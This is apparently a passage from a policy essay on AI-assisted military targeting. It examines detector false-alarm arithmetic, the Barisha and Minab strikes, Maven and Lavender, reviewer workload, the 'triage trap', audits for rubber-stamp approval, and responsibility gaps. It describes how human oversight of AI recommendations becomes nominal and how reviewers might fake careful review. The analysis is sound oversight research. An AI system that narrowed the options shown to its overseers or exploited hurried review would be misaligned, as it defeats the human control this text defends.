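Only about a third of the detector's flags are right, because it wrongly flags 1% of the 9,950 ordinary vehicles and correctly flags 95% of the 50 launchers, which makes about two false alarms for every launcher found. The second check removes nine in ten false alarms and raises the share of correct flags to 81%. The confirmed group still includes about ten ordinary vehicles, and the detector and second check have together missed about seven launchers. A third check of the same quality would raise the share above 97% but miss another four launchers.

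This detector's maker could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate, since it is right about 9,898 of the 10,000 vehicles, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99.5% accurate. A buyer should therefore ask for the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately. For rare targets, the false-alarm rate matters more. If the detector found every launcher instead of 95% of them, the share of correct flags would rise only from 32% to 33%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to 83%.

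The share of correct flags also falls as the force destroys launchers. Once 40 of the 50 are gone, the same detector still flags about a hundred other vehicles but only nine or ten launchers, so fewer than 9% of its flags are correct. Operators who learned in the first week how far to trust it would now trust it too much.

Repeated searches add to the problem. A lorry driver who uses the same road every day has a 1% risk of a false flag each time. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in 100 trips is 63%. A force that stores the flags and discards the uneventful trips will eventually hold records that make most of the regular traffic look suspicious.

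### What a second check has to do

The increase from 32% to 81% depends on the second check not repeating the detector's mistakes. It may repeat them if both looks rely on the same software. Staff can make a check more independent in several ways.

A *different kind of sensor* helps if it measures something that differs between a launcher and whatever the software probably mistook for one. Radar might expose a plywood decoy, because plywood reflects less than steel. It would do little to rule out a drilling rig, which is also made of steel, and an infrared camera would show a warm engine in both. For a rig, a sharper picture of the object on the roof may be better evidence than a reading from another type of sensor.

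*Watching over time* helps if the two explanations predict different behaviour. A drilling crew will eventually unload pipes or start to drill. As with any other look, staff should write down in advance what they expect to see from each kind of crew. An uneventful hour is weak evidence. Suppose a drilling crew visibly works in 60% of hours, and a launcher crew does something that looks like drilling work in 5%. An hour without such work raises the probability of a launcher from 32% to only 53%. Time of day also matters, since a school looks deserted at night.

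*Checking the records* requires no aircraft. The useful date on a database entry is when somebody last examined the site. The file's last-saved date can mislead, because copying an old entry into a new system may make it look recent. If 3% of sites change their use each year (again an invented figure), a ten-year-old entry has a 26% chance of being out of date.

A *no-strike list* records places, such as schools and hospitals, that a force forbids its units to attack. Finding a building on the list should stop an attack, but its absence is much weaker evidence that it isn't such a place, since the list contains only places that somebody has entered. Suppose the list omits a quarter of the schools in a district, and an analyst judges from a picture that a building has a 50% chance of being a school. Its absence from the list should lower that estimate to 20%, which is still far too high to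 ignore.

The analyst should also ask what signs would suggest that the object is civilian. A long object on the roof could equally be a launcher or a rig, but stacked pipes and a water tank would make a rig more likely. For the building, these signs might include gates that open onto the street, washing lines or a play area. Someone other than the person who proposed the target should list the signs, and their absence should count against civilian use only if the picture is clear enough to show them.

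### When the object is right and the target may be wrong

If every check confirms that the vehicle is a launcher, that settles much, though not all, of whether an attack would be lawful. Most labels that software can give settle far less. A car or a house may look the same whether fighters or a family are using it, so even perfect recognition does little to establish whether attacking it would be lawful.

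Identifying an object also does not show what an attack would do to people nearby. Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm, describes the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, who according to his family was standing metres from a parked car when a strike hit it. Even if the car was a lawful target, correctly identifying it could not have shown that the danger to him was acceptable. According to Airwars, an American admission in this case would be the first by any military of civilian harm from AI-assisted strikes.

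A 2019 strike in Syria shows how much can depend on the step from object to target. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the village of Barisha, and most American surveillance was focused on the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that software from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that applies image recognition to drone video and other sources, detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack.

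The strike killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat, who was 35, lost his right arm and some use of his left hand. He told NPR that the three had finished a day's work at an olive press and that his friends were driving him home. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

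As far as anyone has shown, the software correctly detected a vehicle. But the label "vehicle" does not distinguish farm workers from fighters on their way to help al-Baghdadi, and a commander with troops on the ground at night had reason to worry about fighters. The published account does not establish what else the commander knew or whether anybody took another look, so it would be wrong to cite Barisha as a case of software misidentifying a target. Barisha instead illustrates the danger of a detector drawing attention to a previously unnoticed object when people have little time to find out who is inside.

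### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for a toll of at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. A UN mission later reported 157 deaths. According to Just Security, missiles struck the compound three times during morning lessons. After the first impact, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room, and the second missile hit that room directly.

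The school building was once part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images reviewed by NPR, in OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), show that it was walled off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The strike also hit a public health clinic on the base. The New York Times (2026) found other changes in images of the school. The watchtowers near the building had gone, there were three public entrances, play areas had been painted on the asphalt, and the walls had been painted blue and pink.

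A search for civilian features should find those signs. Some are stronger than others, because a barracks may also have a sports field but is unlikely to have pink walls. The school's connection to the Guard could easily have misled an analyst, even though the children were civilians. An Associated Press investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a union representative who said the school was one of more than 30 with the same name, set up for families close to the Guard or other state institutions.

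The American investigators' findings are known only through the press. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps to develop targets, had referred the building to Central Command, the headquarters running the war, with a code that labelled it a military target. According to Just Security, officers there reportedly produced coordinates without checking the data against current images. A US official and another person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post, in a report that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried, that American forces had struck the school, probably because of an intelligence error on the target list.

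The government may already have had the correct information. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, describes an analyst who noticed changes at the site years before the strike. Others missed the analyst's note, partly because the computer systems did not exchange data. If that account is right, another drone flight was unnecessary, and searching the government's own files would have been the easiest useful check.

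In September, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, and that it was not hit by a stray missile or damaged by an attack on the base, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. This is consistent with the reported database error, since a missile aimed using bad information can still hit its intended target. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

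The Pentagon could clear up much of the uncertainty by publishing its inquiry. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Investigators had by then interviewed service members involved in the strike, but a related intelligence review was late, according to a CNN report covered in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had still not published the inquiry in late October.

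### What is known about AI's part in Minab

The United States used AI in the wider campaign. In the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer describes how the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the programme, combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications and proposed ways to strike targets. This does not establish that the system was involved in choosing the school.

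Reports on that question conflict. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) refers to a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, software may still have recommended the site.

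A recommendation by Maven could also mean several things. Image-recognition software might have examined a recent picture and mistaken a school for a barracks. Maven might instead have taken the building from the intelligence agency's data, where it was already labeled as military, and ranked it among other targets. Or staff might have chosen the building themselves and used Maven to plan the attack, which a reporter could loosely describe as a recommendation. Retraining the image-recognition software would help only in the first case. In the second, the system would need a check on the age of its data.

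The published evidence points most clearly to stale data. An AI role in the mistake is reported and plausible, but not shown. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking only whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow, since AI may amplify existing failures even if it did not create the faulty intelligence. Lawfare likewise considers insufficient or inappropriate data the likely cause and warns that AI spreads the effects of such data faster and further. Both points would apply even if Maven never examined a picture of the school.

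The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* says that targeting platforms of this type have functions that flag old data and prompt further checks, including against newer satellite images. It concludes that if old data did go into the system, the failure was preventable. An investigator would therefore want to know whether staff had switched those functions on, and whether a warning appeared and somebody dismissed it. Semafor points out that without a comparison of older and newer images, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military. Semafor's experts did not know whether anyone had asked for such a comparison.

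### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Barisha and Minab cannot show whether AI raises or lowers civilian harm in general, because many strikes in a campaign are never investigated. Airwars and The Intercept have tried to compare whole periods. Maven arrived at an airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises the findings, reports that Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after.

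Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. Minimum deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52. If they had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more strikes and about 19 reflect deadlier ones. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from roughly 1 in 7 (about 9 of 64) to more than 1 in 5 (just over 30 of 153), a difference that could be due to chance.

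A bigger obstacle to blaming Maven is that the rules for strikes changed at nearly the same time. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. The stricter rules therefore applied for about 15 of the 24 months before Maven, and the looser rules applied for all 24 months after it. The rule change alone could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike.

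The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. US Africa Command's own explanation, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019), was that its Somali partners had become more capable and were finding more targets. Its official count was 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018. Maven arrived only in December 2017, so it can hardly explain most of that year's strikes.

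The two causes are hard to separate. From March to December 2017, the rules were already looser but Maven had not arrived, and those months contain few strikes to compare with the months that followed. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so some of the later 153 may have had nothing to do with Maven. The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed and considers it nearly impossible to draw significant conclusions about AI's role from the available cases.

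*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) says there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a more careful claim than the headline suggests. The figures support this claim. They do not support the claim that Maven made targeting less accurate, though a reader who remembers only "25 and 79" will probably believe that it did.

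### The case that AI improves identification

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the reply quoted in Bot Mutiny contains no figures. Although the American advocacy group ARI wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, it calls Maven the clearest available example of automated target recognition that improves accuracy and reduces analysts' errors. This is weak evidence, because ARI gives no error rates and the study it cites for Maven's speed dates from June 2016, the year before the programme began.

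Maven identified objects with roughly 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Manson reports that Maven's first models were at times less than 10% accurate in unfamiliar terrain. That figure may not apply to Somalia, where the Pentagon had collected much of the training video.

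A better argument for AI is that people can examine only so much material. Early in the programme, special operators thought Maven useless and disconnected it, according to Lawfare's account of Manson's book. Then, during a live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. People had also missed the vehicle at Barisha. These are anecdotes, but they show that software and people can miss different things, which is when combining them helps.

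Analysts in Ekelhof's study processed only 10 to 15% of their drone video. If they found 84% of the objects in that portion, they would find 8 to 13% of all the objects. Software that examined all the video would find 60%, or perhaps 30% in bad weather. This rough estimate treats the published accuracy figures as detection rates, which they may not be. It also assumes that analysts chose their video at random, when they presumably studied the most important parts. But the gap is large enough that software would still find more after substantial corrections.

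Lawfare also reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Maven may still have made few mistakes per vehicle, like the invented detector at the start of this section, which makes very few even though two-thirds of its flags are wrong. But the evidence for AI shows only that it *finds* more objects. To show that it *identifies* them better, a force would have to give analysts the same video with and without the software and publish both their misses and their false alarms.

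Software could also search for reasons not to attack. Suppose a force has 1,000 sites in its target database, and 20 of them have changed use since anyone last looked. A program compares old and recent satellite pictures, flagging 90% of the changed sites and 5% of the others. That produces 18 correct flags and 49 wrong ones, so only 27% are right, a lower share than for the launcher detector. But an analyst can dismiss a wrong flag after a few minutes with a photograph, and reviewing the 67 flagged sites finds 18 of the 20 that have changed. The other two stay in the database with their old labels, so someone still has to examine a recent picture of each site before an attack.

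## Keeping human approval real at high speed

An analyst can give 67 flagged sites a few minutes each and finish the same day. In a large war, software may send a headquarters hundreds or thousands of recommendations a day, and staff must divide a fixed amount of time among them.

### How many minutes each recommendation gets

Suppose software issues 1,000 recommendations a day and ten reviewers are on duty at all times. (The figures in this part are invented.) That gives 10 × 24 × 60 = 14,400 minutes of reviewing time a day, or 14.4 minutes per recommendation. If three people must review each recommendation, each person has 4.8 minutes for it.

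Requests for another look reduce these times, because somebody has to review the recommendation again when it comes back with new pictures. The table assumes that it comes back once and the second review takes as long as the first.

| Recommendations a day | Share sent for another look | Reviews a day | Minutes per review, one reviewer | Minutes each, three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 1,000 | 14.4 | 4.8 |
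| 1,000 | 30% | 1,300 | 11.1 | 3.7 |
| 2,000 | None | 2,000 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| 2,000 | 30% | 2,600 | 5.5 | 1.8 |

These figures are generous because they leave out meals and handovers and spread the work evenly over the day. If 400 of the 1,000 recommendations arrive in four busy hours, each gets six minutes.

Suppose a sound review takes one person 12 minutes. Ten reviewers can complete 1,200 a day, enough to review 1,000 recommendations and give up to 200 of them a second look. If recommendations double and staff do not, the queue grows by at least 800 a day. After three days, at least 2,400 recommendations are waiting, which is at least two days' work. The unit can add people, discard recommendations, let them wait or shorten the reviews, and only shortening the reviews needs nobody's permission.

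Delays build up well before the unit reaches its limit. If recommendations arrive at random and review times vary widely, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 3.5 minutes at 1,000 reviews a day and about 25 minutes at 1,150. If reviewers ask for another look at 15% of 1,000 recommendations, the 150 extra reviews make the average wait about seven times as long, and some vehicles will drive off in the meantime. A unit under pressure is likely to stop asking for more looks long before it openly gives up on review.

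### What Maven made faster

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps first experimented with the Maven Smart System in August 2020, in a test that did not go especially well. By 2022, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 20 people using the system did targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the Iraq war in 2003. Kahn and colleagues describe the same record as a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but the comparison measures staff, not time. It also doesn't include an error rate or show what the other 1,980 people used to do. The software removed drudgery if most of them retyped coordinates from one system into another, but it also removed checks if many of them reviewed one another's work.

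Speeding up one step also puts pressure on the next. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that artillery units that receive targets faster will soon run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up too. Faster targeting can overload human reviewers in the same way, but the overload is harder to notice than a lack of shells.

Official statements about the 2026 war against Iran are general. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote on X that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI tools could cut processes from hours or even days to seconds. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee at the end of April that AI brings an advantage in "targeting cycles", according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026).

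Press reports give a more specific account. Kahn and colleagues rely on Katrina Manson's reporting when they write that Central Command used Maven extensively, that information reached senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and that this helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also cite media reports for Maven's importance to the pace of the campaign. Cooper's two claims are compatible, since a process can take seconds while a person still makes the final decision. An overseer would need to know how long that person had for each target, and none of these accounts includes that figure.

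### Lavender: seconds or thresholds?

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, software that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. According to the report, Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. Reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the person was a man. The officers also said that about 10% of the names in a sample checked internally were wrong.

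Ten reviewers on duty at all times could get through 37,000 names in less than a day if they spent 20 seconds on each, but would need 37 days if they spent 14.4 minutes on each.

Israel's military denied the account, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also consider the early reports of decisions made in seconds "likely incorrect". Citing later reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin of The Washington Post, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

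If that is right, the error rate resulted more from policy than from inattention. Suppose commanders accept any name that is 90% likely to be correct. Out of 37,000 names, about 3,700 would be wrong. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes confirming that a name meets that threshold will approve the same people as one who spends 20 seconds. More time helps only if the reviewer has evidence that could expose a wrong name and the authority to reject it. Both explanations can be true, because a force may accept a high error rate and also hurry its reviewers.

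Repetition has made the evidence look stronger than it is. Responsible Statecraft describes approvals cut to "a few seconds of rubber-stamping", but it credits the same +972 report, so it is not a second source. The Lemkin Institute argues on legal grounds that a twenty-second assessment cannot be meaningful control over targeting, which includes considering foreseeable changes in circumstances. That seems right for deciding whether a man belongs to an armed group, but twenty seconds may be plenty of time to see in a clear picture that a supposed launcher is a bus.

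It remains disputed how long reviewers usually spent and what they looked at, whether Lavender proposed targets or only sorted information about them, and how many of the people it marked were attacked on that basis. Review logs could settle much of this, but the Israeli military has not published them.

### The triage trap

Even a patient reviewer can assess only what is on the screen. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes a trap in which software determines which options reach a commander, and distinguishes this from automation bias. Suppose the drone's software has found three vehicles that might be the launcher. An officer who sees all three and picks the wrong one because the software ranked it highest shows automation bias. If the software shows only the highest-ranked vehicle, the officer can approve or refuse it but cannot choose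 another. Training in scepticism may help with automation bias, but it does little for an officer who doesn't know that other vehicles were found.

Talbert saw something similar in an exercise. A team playing the enemy used software to monitor a hotel's cameras. The person they were following lowered their head, put on a simple disguise and left by a side exit. The software ranked that camera's feed below others with better matches. When another sensor suggested the person had gone, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised the person's uneven gait. The analyst could correct the mistake because the footage still existed and a source outside the software gave them a reason to check it.

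Rosen and Anderson-Samways also worry about options that never appear on the screen. Talbert blames institutions more than software and wants military doctrine to state when a system must show competing explanations, other targets or its own uncertainty, even if this slows the decision. If each recommendation comes with two alternatives that take two minutes each to consider, the alternatives take up four of the 14.4 minutes available for each recommendation at 1,000 recommendations a day, and four of the 7.2 available at 2,000.

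This remedy is incomplete because the same software would choose the alternatives. A reviewer also needs material the software did not select, such as a random sample of what it discarded.

### The case for speed

The best argument for fast decisions is that a slow one can be useless. If a launcher will fire in ten minutes, a recommendation that waits 25 minutes in a queue comes too late to stop it. In Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), the retired general Eric Wesley and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, add that a last-second approval may be worth little. They give the example of an operator who has been awake for 18 hours, is under fire and has seconds to confirm what the software has already classified, and say the click may "become a ritual".

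They would put human judgment earlier. A commander might set the target characteristics, the confidence thresholds and the conditions for aborting, then authorise a system to attack enemy armoured vehicles inside a fixed area for one hour. They accept that the standard should vary with the risk, with the strictest direct review in populated areas and wherever the target is a person. Even under their scheme, then, a human would closely review the vehicle at the edge of the town. Attacks without such a review still face Sari's objection that nobody can verify a particular target before the system has found it.

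Wesley and Poynton also cite a retired general, John Murray, who recalled that a soldier could qualify as a tank gunner by getting 80% of vehicle flash cards right, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8% on recognition tasks. These were different tests. Where launchers are as rare as in the invented region of 10,000 vehicles, most flags from software with 98.8% accuracy could still be false.

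They wrote in response to a House bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. The sponsors' summary, in *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026) from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, calls for "meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop" before an intentionally lethal strike, so the bill does not require a final click. It exempts missile defence, where some threats arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. According to Small Wars Journal, it would also require forces, for five years, to verify targets against a second source that AI did not generate on its own. This could do more than an approval button to keep review real, because the reviewer could compare that source with the software's answer. But if finding it took five minutes each time, 1,000 recommendations would take 5,000 of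 the 14,400 minutes.

Another argument for speed is that it frees people for harder questions. Kahn hopes software can take over technical detail so people can spend more time on choices such as how to comply with the law of armed conflict. The force decides whether they do. In the invented unit, keeping ten reviewers on duty takes about thirty people on eight-hour shifts. Adding sixty more people would triple the time available for each recommendation, to 43 minutes, and sixty is a small fraction of the 1,980 posts in the Airborne Corps comparison. If the force instead uses the people it frees to process more targets, reviewers get no extra time for each recommendation.

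In remarks published in July 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Emelia Probasco objects to software that simply answers "yes" or "no" when a soldier asks whether an attack is lawful. She is more hopeful about software that helps the soldier find evidence faster, as long as the soldier still has time to consider it. Probasco, who operated the Aegis missile-defence system at age 26, also warns that a human in the loop is not automatically a failsafe. People need training, certification and regular exercises, and she says a state that won't pay for these "has already delegated the decision to the machine".

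### The September hearing

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon or a targeting unit, so their warning is expert opinion, not a report from people who review these decisions.

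Two of these organisations had set out their concerns in June. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes armed forces using AI in decisions about whom to target, what force to use and how to weigh expected harm to civilians. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) calls on companies and states to stop supplying AI for the "kill chain".

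Critics and defenders of faster targeting thus agree that a final click of approval is weak evidence of human judgment. Wesley and Poynton conclude that commanders should exercise judgment earlier, while Amnesty and its co-signatories conclude that the software should not be used in the kill chain. Halting its use completely would certainly end hurried approvals of AI recommendations. Depending on how broadly the kill chain is defined, a halt might also remove software that checks for reasons not to attack, such as a tool comparing old and new pictures that could have flagged the school in Minab.

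### Signs that approval is nominal

If a unit keeps adequate logs, an auditor can check them for approvals given without real review. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. A force that cannot determine whether AI was used also cannot measure how carefully anyone reviewed the AI's output.

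*Very short review times* are the most obvious sign, but an average can hide them. If reviewers approve 900 recommendations in 20 seconds each and spend 141 minutes on each of the other 100, the average is still 14.4 minutes. The auditor should compare individual times with the minimum time the required work takes. For example, a reviewer who must watch a 40-second clip cannot do so in 20 seconds. A quick rejection is less worrying, since one glance may show that the supposed launcher is a bus.

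If reviewers reject almost nothing, they may be approving by habit, or the software may be making very few mistakes. An auditor can tell which only by checking how often the software was wrong.

The sign most relevant to collection is that reviewers never ask for another look. If they handle hundreds of doubtful pictures in a month without requesting a new one, they are probably treating the software's score as the answer. Or they may have given up asking because the collection manager never has a drone free, which a log of refused requests would show. Comparing requests with the length of the queue is also useful. If reviewers ask for another look at 20% of recommendations on quiet nights and 2% on busy ones, with similar pictures on both, they are verifying less because they are busy.

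Identical written reasons don't necessarily mean careless approval, because a legal office may have supplied the wording and it may fit forty vehicles in a row. The auditor can swap the reasons in two files and ask a colleague whether anything is wrong. If the colleague doesn't notice the swap, the reasons record nothing specific to either vehicle.

Reviewers who know that auditors watch these figures can leave a file open for five minutes or reject a few recommendations at random to appear careful. Warning signs in the log are therefore a reason to run a planted-error test, but a log without them does not remove the need for one.

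### Remedies and what they cost

The workload arithmetic is a reason to cap the number of recommendations reviewed each day. With 12-minute reviews and one recommendation in five going back for another look, ten reviewers can handle 1,000 recommendations a day, with no slack for busy hours. Anything above the cap should wait or expire without approval. If the software issues 2,000, half get no review that day, and some of those may be real launchers that go on to fire. Someone also has to choose which half to review. If the software ranks them, the cap worsens the triage trap, so the unit should fill part of its daily quota at random, although each random case displaces one that the software ranked higher.

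*More time for doubtful cases* means less time for the others unless the force adds staff. Giving 200 cases 40 minutes each leaves eight minutes for each of the remaining 800. If the software's confidence score determines which cases count as doubtful, the mistakes with the highest scores will be among the 800. Wesley and Poynton's criteria, a populated area or a human target, avoid this problem because they do not depend on the classifier's score, but they would still leave less time to catch a mistake in open country.

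Talbert proposes smaller changes to the work itself. One is to hide the confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgment. This is easy to do, but it protects less than hiding the label too, because the analyst still sees the recommendation. Another is to have the decision-maker write one sentence on why this target meets the criteria now. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 sentences take 500 minutes, about 3.5% of the reviewers' day. Talbert admits that such rules can turn into ritual under pressure, which is how the identical reasons arise. Having one person find targets and another authorise attacks takes more staff and adds delay. The easiest change is to make questioning a target as simple as approving it, because if a challenge takes five clicks and an approval takes one, people will tend to approve. Talbert argues for these measures but gives no test results.

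*Authority to pause* lets a supervisor stop approvals when the queue passes a set limit or reviewers start missing planted errors. At 1,000 recommendations a day, a one-hour pause leaves about 42 waiting. A unit that can review 1,200 a day then needs five hours to catch up, provided reviewers don't ask for another look at any of them. Targets may escape or fire during the delay. An enemy who learns the rule could also set out decoys to trigger a pause. Defences against incoming missiles should therefore be exempt, and someone who isn't judged on the unit's output should decide when to resume.

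None of this works if reviewers suffer for being careful, so a force also needs to *protect those who refuse*. At 12 minutes a review, a reviewer who never asks for another look decides five recommendations an hour. One who asks for another look at about 30% of them decides fewer than four, and will look slow in a report that counts only decisions. Talbert warns that no interface can preserve judgment if people's careers suffer when they exercise it. A force could count a request for another look as completed work and forbid commanders to penalise reviewers who honestly refuse and record a reason.

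Some refusals will be mistakes, and a launcher that a reviewer wrongly dismissed may kill soldiers. Someone outside the unit should therefore check refusals as well as approvals. A reviewer who turns down nearly everything may need more training or a different job, but that decision should depend on test results, not on the length of the queue.

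## Assigning responsibility after a wrongful strike

When a commander wrongly refuses to collect more intelligence before a strike, the strike may kill the wrong people, and someone must then determine who is responsible. A reviewer can also err by refusing a valid target, which may let a launcher fire.

Suppose that during the patrol at the edge of the town (all details are invented), the software proposes sending the second drone, which could arrive in eight minutes. The commander declines, giving "time" as the reason although the vehicle has been parked since dawn, and orders an attack. The missile destroys the vehicle, which turns out to be a drilling rig, and the home beside it. The strike kills a family of four and the two men who were drilling their well.

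| | What they knew | What they controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The label, the 70% and a cropped picture | Whether to pass on the proposal for another look, which they did |
| Analyst | That the long object on the roof might be a mast | The summary for the commander, which said "probable launcher" and left out the mast |
| Commander | The score, the proposal and the eight minutes | Whether to wait, and whether to attack |
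| Developer | That the software had no label for drilling rigs | The list of labels, the display, and a manual that mentions the missing label on page 40 |
| Procurement official | That nobody had tested the software in a district like this one | Whether to demand a test, and a warning on the screen |
| State | That another unit had reported two mislabelled rigs a month earlier | The rules, the staffing, and whether such reports reach other units |

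The commander bears the most responsibility because they knew of the doubt and had the time and authority to reduce it, while the operator bears the least. The analyst left out the detail most likely to have changed the commander's mind. The developer disclosed the defect where few people would read it, and the procurement official could have prevented the same error in every unit that uses the software. Perhaps no one within the state knew about both the earlier reports and this attack.

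Writers on responsibility call this the problem of *many hands*, and it is much older than AI. In April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. According to *Cutting the Cord* (Trsek, 2014), the crew of a radar aircraft knew about the helicopters but did not tell the fighter pilots, the helicopters' identification equipment had the wrong settings, and the pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Soviet-made helicopters. The Air Force tried only one officer, who had served on the radar aircraft, and a court martial acquitted him.

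However, holding one of these people responsible does not necessarily make the others less responsible. The developer's poor manual does not make the commander's refusal any more reasonable.

### Where the accountability gap comes from

An *accountability gap* exists when a wrong has occurred but nobody can fairly or practically make anyone answer for it. Philosophers have mostly worried about fairness, and much of their debate goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which concerns machines that learn.

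Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they knew about and could control. For an ordinary machine, responsibility depends largely on the manual, which specifies how the machine will behave. An operator who uses the machine accordingly accepts responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if it behaves differently. But a machine that keeps learning after it is sold changes its own rules, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour.

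The drone's classifier does not fit this description if the force's version does not change during use. The label for drilling rigs was already missing when the software left the developer, and a test could have exposed the omission. Matthias also points out that nobody can inspect a neural network to see what information it lacks. This is a difficulty in general, but here someone could have found the omission by reading the list of labels, which was a page of text.

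In a more relevant footnote in the same paper, Matthias considers having a human expert check a machine's lung cancer diagnoses and take responsibility for them. He rejects this because the machine is meant for places that have no expert. A force that buys targeting software because it has too few analysts will similarly struggle to provide the careful human check that would justify holding a human responsible.

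Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that using autonomous weapons is wrong because a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, and nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths these weapons cause. He imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. In his view, blaming the programmers would be unfair if they had warned of the danger, or if the machine had learned to make choices they could not predict. Blaming the commander would also be unfair, because the machine chose the target, and blaming the machine makes no sense if nobody can punish it.

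A person made the decision in the invented strike, and Sparrow accepts that human approval avoids the responsibility gap in the short to medium term. But he thinks a version of the gap returns when people rely crucially on an AI's information, as when a fighter pilot attacks an aircraft that a computer has marked as hostile. The commander also acted on an unchecked label, though he had at least eight minutes and the offer of a better view, while the pilot may have only seconds. Offering another look narrows the gap because it gives the person deciding a way to check the label. If the software had reported 98% and proposed nothing, the commander would have been much more like the pilot.

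Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, rely less on machines that learn or act alone. They argue that complex organisations can produce gaps by themselves and that AI makes these worse. They distinguish four:

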